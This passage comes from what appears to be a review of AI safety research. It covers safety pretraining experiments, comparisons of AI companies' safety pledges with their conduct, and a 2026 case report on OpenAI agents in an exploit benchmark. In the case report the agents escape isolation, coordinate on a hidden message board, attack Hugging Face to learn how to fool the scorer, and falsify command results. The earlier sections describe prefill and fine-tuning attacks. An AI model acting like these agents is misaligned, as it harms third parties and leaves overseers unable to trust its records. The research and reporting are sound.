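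O'Brien and colleagues offer a speculative way to reconcile these results with their own success. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen because the recipe is precise and appears in few documents. A model can pick up rudeness or a readiness to obey from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge. This explanation fits the experiments so far. If it is right, a developer should filter out weapons research but rewrite hate speech.

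The timing of the changes matters too. Sam and colleagues started them at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 per cent of the 600 billion tokens, or after 60 per cent, and used only safe text before that. With ordinary text generation, the models that started after 20 per cent best withstood the mathematics fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked better, probably because the model had longer to associate the marker with harm. Models that started later also saw less safety text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. But more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

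### Text about well-behaved AI

A pretraining corpus contains a lot about AI, including films about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. A model playing an AI assistant may draw on these descriptions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. They had other AI models write millions of articles, stories and lecture transcripts about AI systems in difficult situations, then added enough of these to make up about 1 per cent of the training text.

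The test put the model in a situation and offered it two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining text | Situations that the added documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
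| Ordinary, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The advantage persisted after post-training. After training on more than two million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained on text about aligned AI.

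These figures probably exaggerate the difference in behavior. For each situation in the first column, the training data could have included thousands of documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well. The second column partly addresses this objection, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Picking the better of two described actions is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with tools, which models of this size cannot attempt.

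The comparison with post-training was not quite fair either. The safety examples in post-training mainly covered dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviors might have closed much of the gap. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use it to explain why their best model got slightly worse during post-training.

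After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one, which complicates the idea that models simply adopt the behaviour described in their training data. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly in general.

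### Dual-use facts and safety judgements

A model can learn something dangerous from a corpus in which every document is acceptable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted the statement that a certain drug causes heart failure as safe, because doctors and patients need to know it. They counted the reverse, naming a drug in answer to someone who wants to cause heart failure, as harmful. They removed every harmful statement and pretrained a small model on the rest.

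The model still inferred the reverse. After post-training it refused direct requests, but an attacker who wrote the first word of its reply got harmful answers about 31 per cent of the time. In a separate test without that trick, the model gave harmful answers 43 per cent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated the problem but reduced accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 per cent. A filter that reads one document at a time cannot detect this harm, because it came from how someone used a fact.

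Li and colleagues therefore proposed Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into passages of about 100 words and added a judgement after each, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. They ended the document after any "unsafe" judgement, so that the model would learn to stop after labelling its own text unsafe. In the invented world, the method cut harmful answers to about 8 per cent when the attacker wrote the start of the reply and 2 per cent after fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy.

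For a more realistic test, they pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. They also trained a version that was given the safety judgements only in post-training, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of the same safeguard applied early and late. Out of 1,000 unsafe replies, the late version would miss about 197 and the early version about 88, though the early version raised slightly more false alarms. Harmless fine-tuning weakened neither version much, but training on harmful examples quickly made the late version stop checking for safety. The early version judged safety better at every size tested, up to 4 billion weights, but its lead shrank as the models got larger, so the gain could be small in a leading model.

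The protection also depends on who controls the model. In the main test, the provider mixed about 30 of its own examples into the attacker's training data and made every reply begin with a safety judgement. After harmful fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time with these measures and 79.5 per cent without them. A company that publishes its weights would therefore get little protection from the method.

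### Early and late safety on the same measures

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training could transfer safety from SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, to models with ordinary pretraining. The ordinary model, the student, generated replies to prompts from the safety data. At each token, training moved the student's next-token probabilities towards SafeLM's. Because the student learned from its own replies, it could correct mistakes that SafeLM would never have made. A student trained on SafeLM's replies instead was no more robust than one with ordinary safety post-training.

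All three models below have 1.7 billion weights. The middle columns show how often they answered harmful requests before and after harmless mathematics training:

| Model | Before | After | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining, safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SafeLM, same post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary pretraining, taught by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

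SafeLM barely beat guessing on two of the four general tests. Shang and colleagues treat this as a likely effect of safety pretraining, whereas Maini and colleagues had found no such loss. The amount of pretraining probably explains most of the difference. The ordinary model in this comparison, SmolLM2, was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, against 600 billion in the experiments of Sam and colleagues. Their models, which followed SafeLM's recipe, were about equally weak whether or not they had seen any rewritten text or refusals, so the safety data probably did little to weaken them. But a weak model may also be less able to write an answer that counts as harmful, which could partly explain SafeLM's 0.8 per cent.

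The student does not have this problem, because it started from the same base model as the model with ordinary safety training. Its rate of 5.2 per cent, against 14.2 for that model, is good evidence that safety learned in pretraining lasts longer and that a developer can transfer some of it. The benefit was smaller in larger models from another family. The rate after the mathematics training fell from 18.7 to 11.6 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and from 16.7 to 11.9 per cent for one with 8 billion.

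Deliberate attacks shrank the benefit further. Shang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the mathematics problems with harmful examples and tested the models on a different set of requests. The student gave harmful answers 51 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the model given ordinary safety training. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the two models did equally badly. SafeLM itself was still much safer, at 23 per cent.

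Other measured losses in capability are modest. The models that had read about aligned AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

Pretraining and post-training differ more in how much computing time it takes to fix a mistake. Each pretraining run in these experiments took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, a leading chip, and a leading company's run would take vastly more. The automated researchers in Anthropic's study, by contrast, could try a new post-training method on a small model in half an hour on one chip. A developer that corrects failures by trial and error will therefore get many more attempts in post-training.

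Some of these methods can be applied near the end of pretraining, which reduces this disadvantage. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were included throughout. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the extra training took about 36 chip-hours. A company could repeat this training whenever it found a flaw in the documents.

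If a filter wrongly removes a useful textbook, developers can add it back in later training. But once a model has learned from a dangerous document that the filter missed, the only thorough remedy is another pretraining run. Filtering itself takes little computation; the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent as much as training did.

### What later training may undo

Most of these studies end with a few thousand steps of ordinary fine-tuning, but leading developers now follow pretraining with long periods of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. This can favour unsafe shortcuts, so it may weaken the safety learned in pretraining much more than fine-tuning on a set of mathematics examples does. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

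*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It compared otherwise identical models whose pretraining ended with 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text. During the same reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle, the model that had finished on safety text lost far less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is encouraging, but the puzzle did not reward deception or breaking into servers, so the experiment did not test whether the effect holds when training rewards such behavior.

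A check on another family of models, Pythia, found that after the first stage of post-training, the version with safety text refused harmful requests less often than the version without it. It refused them more often only after a second stage, which trained the models on a general-purpose set of better and worse answers. A developer that tested only after the first stage would have chosen the wrong model.

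Results for image generators are less hopeful. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator pretrained without any images labelled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures 16.6 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it on only safe images raised this to 25.3 per cent, a larger increase than in generators whose training data had included some unsafe images. Language models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce the benefit of filtering pretraining data, as well as that of post-training.

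Researchers at Meta have moved reinforcement learning into pretraining. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, had a finished model rewrite the next stretch of each document and judge several attempts by the new model to continue it. Training then favoured the continuations that the judge preferred. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, this improved safety by 18.5 per cent relative to ordinary continued pretraining. The method teaches a model to steer away from an unsafe beginning, which a filtered corpus cannot do, but the result does not show how well this behaviour would survive long training that rewards finishing tasks.

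### Building a safe model or correcting it sooner

Filtering specialised knowledge out of the pretraining data comes closest to building a safe model. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious cannot explain it from memory, whatever its goals are and however cleverly someone asks. But filtering protects only against harms that require the missing knowledge, so the model could still deceive its users or attack a computer system.

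The other methods are better understood as correction done earlier in training. As in post-training, somebody has to name a kind of harm, find examples and show the model something better. A failure that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the rewritten documents and the post-training examples. Most of these models still learn by predicting human text, whereas Scientist AI would change the training objective. None of the experiments provides a guarantee like the one Bengio and colleagues are trying to prove.

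The new methods also rely on models that developers made safe in the old way. For SafeLM, GPT-4 supplied the labels for the classifiers and a Llama model rewrote documents. In Meta's experiment, a finished model acted as the judge. If those models miss some kind of harm, the mistake can affect billions of tokens before anyone tests the result.

When safety is built into pretraining, the developer still controls it by choosing the corpus, deciding what counts as harmful, picking the tests and grading the answers. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies said they filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked that it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives an example of limited filtering. The developer removed personal data and sexual content but left filters for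 individual harms to future models. For the rest, it relied on post-training, with a separate safety model whose behaviour it merged into the final one.

Maini and colleagues propose that anyone releasing a dataset publish a report card showing how much harmful text of each type it contains. This would help outsiders compare datasets, although the scores would depend on the classifier used to produce them. Releasing the model has already proved more useful, because SafeLM's public weights allowed other teams to attack it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples and then got harmful answers from it more than 75 per cent of the time. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from the same project did not consistently resist such attacks better than unfiltered ones.

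An inspector could use the same kind of attack to check a company's claim that its model lacks some dangerous knowledge. If a few dozen steps of fine-tuning bring the knowledge back, post-training had only hidden it. If it takes thousands of steps and a large set of specialist documents, the claim is probably true. Missing knowledge is therefore much easier to verify than good intentions, but the inspector would need the company's permission to fine-tune a model with private weights.

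## Studies that compare companies' promises with their conduct

Several groups of researchers have scored AI companies' promises to try to find out whether the companies keep them, a question that experiments on models cannot answer. The scores are a good record of what companies have promised and published, but much weaker evidence of what their staff do.

### How a pledge becomes a score

Most pledges are too vague to mark as kept or broken, so researchers first split them into narrower criteria. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) passed a company on this pledge if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority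 to deal with risks. Only Google and the start-up Inflection passed.

As evidence, Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies. They excluded leaks and press coverage so that each company would control its own score.

Two of the researchers then separately graded all 480 entries (30 criteria for each of 16 companies). They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, which the researchers call substantial agreement, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two graders who passed companies at random, at the final pass rate, would have agreed about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect, partly because the commitments were so loosely worded.

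Weighting also affects the result. The researchers counted every criterion equally, so a commitment they split into seven criteria counted more than three times as much as one they split into two. Counting every commitment equally instead would have lowered the average score from 53 to 49 per cent and moved Microsoft ahead of Google into third place.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They said they would follow the commitments until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House set up no way to monitor what they did. There were eight commitments:

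| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test models for misuse, societal and national security risks | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Limit access to unreleased weights and watch for insider threats | 17% or 23% |
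| Reporting by outsiders | Reward people who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Marking AI content | Watermark AI-made audio and images or record their origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and risks | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and educate the public about AI | 35% |

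The high score for marking AI content is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models but still received credit on most of the criteria. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies that signed early scored much higher:

| Signed | Overall scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
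| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The study cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety practices, or from that of being a large developer with more to publish. Six of the seven early signatories were the Forum's only members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored no better than the weakest companies in the September group. The early group's higher scores therefore do not establish that its members took their promises more seriously. Wang and colleagues suspect that the group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

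Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The three criteria were general security practices, a programme to detect insider threats and limits on which staff can access the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft met two of them, and Amazon and Google met one. Ten other companies met none.

The table gives two averages because the study reports Palantir's score inconsistently. The text counts Palantir among the companies that scored zero on weight security, but the detailed scores give it full marks. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the graders may have decided that Palantir had nothing to secure. Giving Palantir full marks instead of zero raises the industry average from 17 to 23 per cent and Palantir's own total from 37 to 47 per cent.

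### Grading the frontier safety frameworks

Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of conduct, whereas the research group SaferAI graded the promises themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which first appeared in December 2025, assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The evaluators scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and marked down phrases such as "may consider".

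Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42 with 24. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore promise much more by adopting provisions that others already have.

One of the weakest elements was the search for dangers that nobody has identified yet. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on this and the rest scored no more than 10 per cent, even though post-training works least well against failures that nobody thought to test for. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and none defined that limit by both the severity of a harm and its probability. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system was 6 per cent. All twelve companies scored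 zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The arithmetic behind one of OpenAI's entries shows how little a single promise counts. Three criteria make up the evaluation's transparency group, each with a third of the weight. OpenAI scored 75 per cent for disclosing its risk assessments, 75 for describing its governance structure and 10 for sharing information with peers and governments. Its score for the group is therefore

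(75 + 75 + 10) ÷ 3 = 53.3 per cent

Transparency is one of six groups under governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. If the six groups count equally, transparency has a weight of 1/24. The description of OpenAI's governance structure then adds 75 ÷ 3 ÷ 24, or about 1.04 percentage points, to its total of 33 per cent, and information sharing adds 0.14 points. Anthropic's one-point lead means very little, because matching Anthropic's 90 per cent on information sharing would have raised OpenAI's total by 1.1 points and left the two companies roughly level.

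OpenAI's 10 per cent from SaferAI also seems inconsistent with its full marks for information sharing in the White House study. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for an agreement that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test its models. The SaferAI evaluators read only the company's framework, which mentions working with government but does not specify what OpenAI would share. Both marks are defensible, but a reader who saw only one could badly misjudge how much OpenAI tells the government.

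### Grok 4 and the missing model card

The same evaluation gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 75 per cent for its commitment to publish information about risks. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety test results, although its framework had promised to share such results. SaferAI's evaluators cite this as a broken commitment, but it did not affect xAI's score because they graded only the framework's text.

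xAI had a partial answer. Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, replied to critics on the social network X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card that August. This answers the charge that xAI did no testing, but not the charge that it withheld the results when people began using the model. The framework was also still a draft in July, which makes the broken promise somewhat less serious.

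The final framework also appeared in August, without the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests had exceeded those thresholds. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with a statement that it "may" do so. Someone who compared only the August framework with the August model card would find much less to criticise.

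Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. The new version replaced the names of three safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example of how much faster AI research would have to become to count as dangerous. The evaluators concede that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company discloses. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether either explanation applied. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published its reasons at length when it removed its pledge to pause unilaterally.

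### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on both their promises and their conduct. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, including safety benchmarks, serious incidents, whistleblowing and lobbying. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in six areas and decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

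The highest overall grade was Anthropic's C+. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival, the best grade was a D+ and six companies failed. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta rose from D to D+, xAI fell from D to F, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute also added two headings, on incidents and military use, so the editions are not perfectly comparable.

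The reviewers could consider conduct, so they could mark a company down for undermining a good policy. For example, they found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but objected that Meta was enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging it. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development.

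The three sets of scores can be compared for the companies that appear in at least two of them:

| Company | White House commitments, to the end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not included |
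| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not included |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not included |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not included |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 (F) |

The rankings are broadly similar, which gives some reason to trust them. But the graders relied on many of the same kinds of public documents, so they could all have made the same mistakes. The scores themselves depend more on the graders' standards than on the companies. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a minimum constructive step, whereas SaferAI measured companies against an ideal drawn from industries with decades of practice. Anthropic could therefore score 80 per cent in one study and 34 per cent in the other without any change in its conduct.

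### Silence, published detail and the choice of criteria

In the White House study, a zero means only that the graders found no adequate published evidence. If what companies publish is true, then

average score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises that companies document publicly

An average of 17 per cent on weight security could mean that companies met 17 per cent of the criteria and documented all of it, or that they met 85 per cent and documented a fifth of it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and publishing details about security can help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had disclosed something on each security criterion, so the others could too. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not make a lack of disclosure evidence of poor security.

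Companies have also been publishing less. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic measure of what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly included companies, though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency. Further declines in transparency could lower companies' safety scores even if their conduct stays the same.

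Researchers can ask companies to fill the gaps, but many do not answer. In 2026, five of the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute responded to its survey. Five of eight had responded the previous time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Even a full answer would be the company's own account, which the graders usually could not check.

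Detailed published promises can also make a company look more careful than it is. G42 scored 90 per cent for promising annual external audits, well above OpenAI's 50 per cent for external review. SaferAI's evaluators suggest that companies outside the leading group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The evaluators checked whether a framework described a process but could not judge whether the process was good, so a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model could earn the same mark as a well-chosen one.

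Tests of the models themselves provide a partial check. Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such tests in 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports very different results for two Google models. Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3 per cent of cases. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A single grade for Google could not have predicted both results. These results may also be distorted if models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

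The criteria also reflect the graders' views about what a responsible company should do. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a statement it had organised in October 2025 against the race to superintelligence. These are only two of 37 headings, so they probably have little effect on the final grades. The choice of reviewers may matter more. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong kind of technology, so he is unlikely to give any company that builds it high marks for existential safety.

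SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier paper that three of its evaluators had co-written. It had also helped G42 write the framework that came third, and it disclosed this conflict of interest. But SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 of its scores, and Wang and colleagues did so for all 480 of theirs, so readers can regrade any entry. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its seven reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a B and a D.

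### Whether the promises changed anything

Even a perfect score would not show that a promise had any effect, because the company might have done the same things without it. For example, all 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, but they needed to do that anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, more than 15 months after most of them had signed, and did not compare their practices before and after the pledge.

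To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what the signatories did before they signed and what similar companies did without signing. In an invented example, 30 per cent of signatories had a programme to detect insider threats before signing, and 60 per cent had one two years later. Over the same period, the share rose from 20 to 40 per cent among similar companies that did not sign. The signatories improved by 30 percentage points and the others by 20, so the estimated effect of signing is 10 points.

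That estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount. This is doubtful, because a company that already plans to improve has the most reason to sign. There were also only 16 signatories, so each accounts for about 6 points. The supposed effect therefore amounts to fewer than two companies and could easily be due to chance.

Internal records would help more than another round of grading. An auditor could compare a company's security budget, access rules and test plans before and after a pledge, and ask staff the reasons for any changes. As a modest start, Wang and colleagues propose that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. The second answer would be hard to verify, and companies have an obvious reason to credit the pledge.

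Decisions that go against a company's interests are better evidence that its promises affect its conduct. If a company wanted to launch a model but delayed after tests showed that the model had crossed a threshold set before the results were known, the promise probably changed what the company did. Researchers would still need the minutes of the meeting where the company decided on the delay to rule out other explanations, such as an unfinished product or a threat of legal action.

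## Case reports: the agent incidents of 2026

When an AI agent attacks another organisation, the victim has its own records, which the developer does not control. The incidents of 2026 are therefore a harder test of self-supervision than any grading of published policies. In most of them, agents broke into or misused outside systems during training or testing, despite constraints that should have prevented it. How well developers supervised themselves can be judged by who noticed, how soon the developers told those affected, and what they changed.

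### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without direct internet access. As OpenAI acknowledged, it ran the models with reduced safeguards because its usual filters would have hidden what they could do, so isolation was the main constraint left.

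The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet and found one another through a shared internal service, where they set up an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the board sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

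Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

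On 19 July OpenAI received an alert that agents were taking over parts of its own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore needed Hugging Face's records to establish what its agents had done. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public on 21 July, ten days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had by then reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

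The first public account left out four other services that the agents had accessed. OpenAI disclosed these on 30 July, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Its technical report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
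- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using a shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the service down, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws it had found.
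- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. Agents were back on the internet within a day.

The security tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, but people then made the wrong decisions. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although staff had identified it more than a week earlier. A developer can have all the evidence and still fail to get it to the people making decisions. An outside body that relied on briefings from those leaders would also have missed the problem.

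Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Its report does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, so it is unclear from the episode whether commercial pressure played a part. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people told Reuters that colleagues had taken security concerns to OpenAI's executives and board. Some of them also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a thorough security review. OpenAI replied that it periodically checks the security of those tools.

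After the attack, OpenAI removed the shared service from its research environment, restricted internet access and required stronger isolation for risky tests. It also extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. The monitoring had previously concentrated on agents that staff used for coding. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

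Shutting down the research model also took longer than it first appeared. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use and shut it down.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, and two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at its offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. During the first visit, which lasted two days, they received only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR says this substantially deepened its understanding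 of the attack.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, excluded the sightings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its planned fixes, and the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the investigation, but very little about how well OpenAI supervised them.

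The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away for safety. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it read. METR did not catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls during editing. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator that depends on companies'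 invitations has a reason to soften its criticism.

Even so, METR improved the public record. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions to their exercises, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions to prevent a repeat would therefore not remove the main motive.

The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found clear signs of falsified command results in at least 96 of the transcripts it received, about 7 per cent, though all the cases it found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI may have been describing different runs, but anyone who read only its report would probably conclude that the records were intact.

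In late July, before agreeing terms with OpenAI, METR set out what a full investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

### Failures of configuration and failures of training

The Hugging Face incident involved both a configuration failure and a training failure. A configuration failure is a mistake in the set-up around a model, such as a test environment with a route to the internet. A training failure is a model's tendency to do things its developers do not want.

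The exercises were part of the configuration. The 898 exercises included 198 that no model has ever solved, and many of these were probably impossible, though nobody had intended that. The unsolved exercises made up 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. If OpenAI had removed the impossible exercises, far fewer agents would have looked for a way to cheat.

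But the faulty exercise does not explain why an agent would attack another company. The agents had instructions to use only the software flaw they had been assigned, and METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the research into cheating to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

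OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. It reviewed old records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, submitted a copy and received the reward. Each such reward taught the model to cheat. Yoshua Bengio also proposed in September that models learn to cheat when graders fail to notice cheating and reward it, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI, inclusiv o plată neautorizată*.

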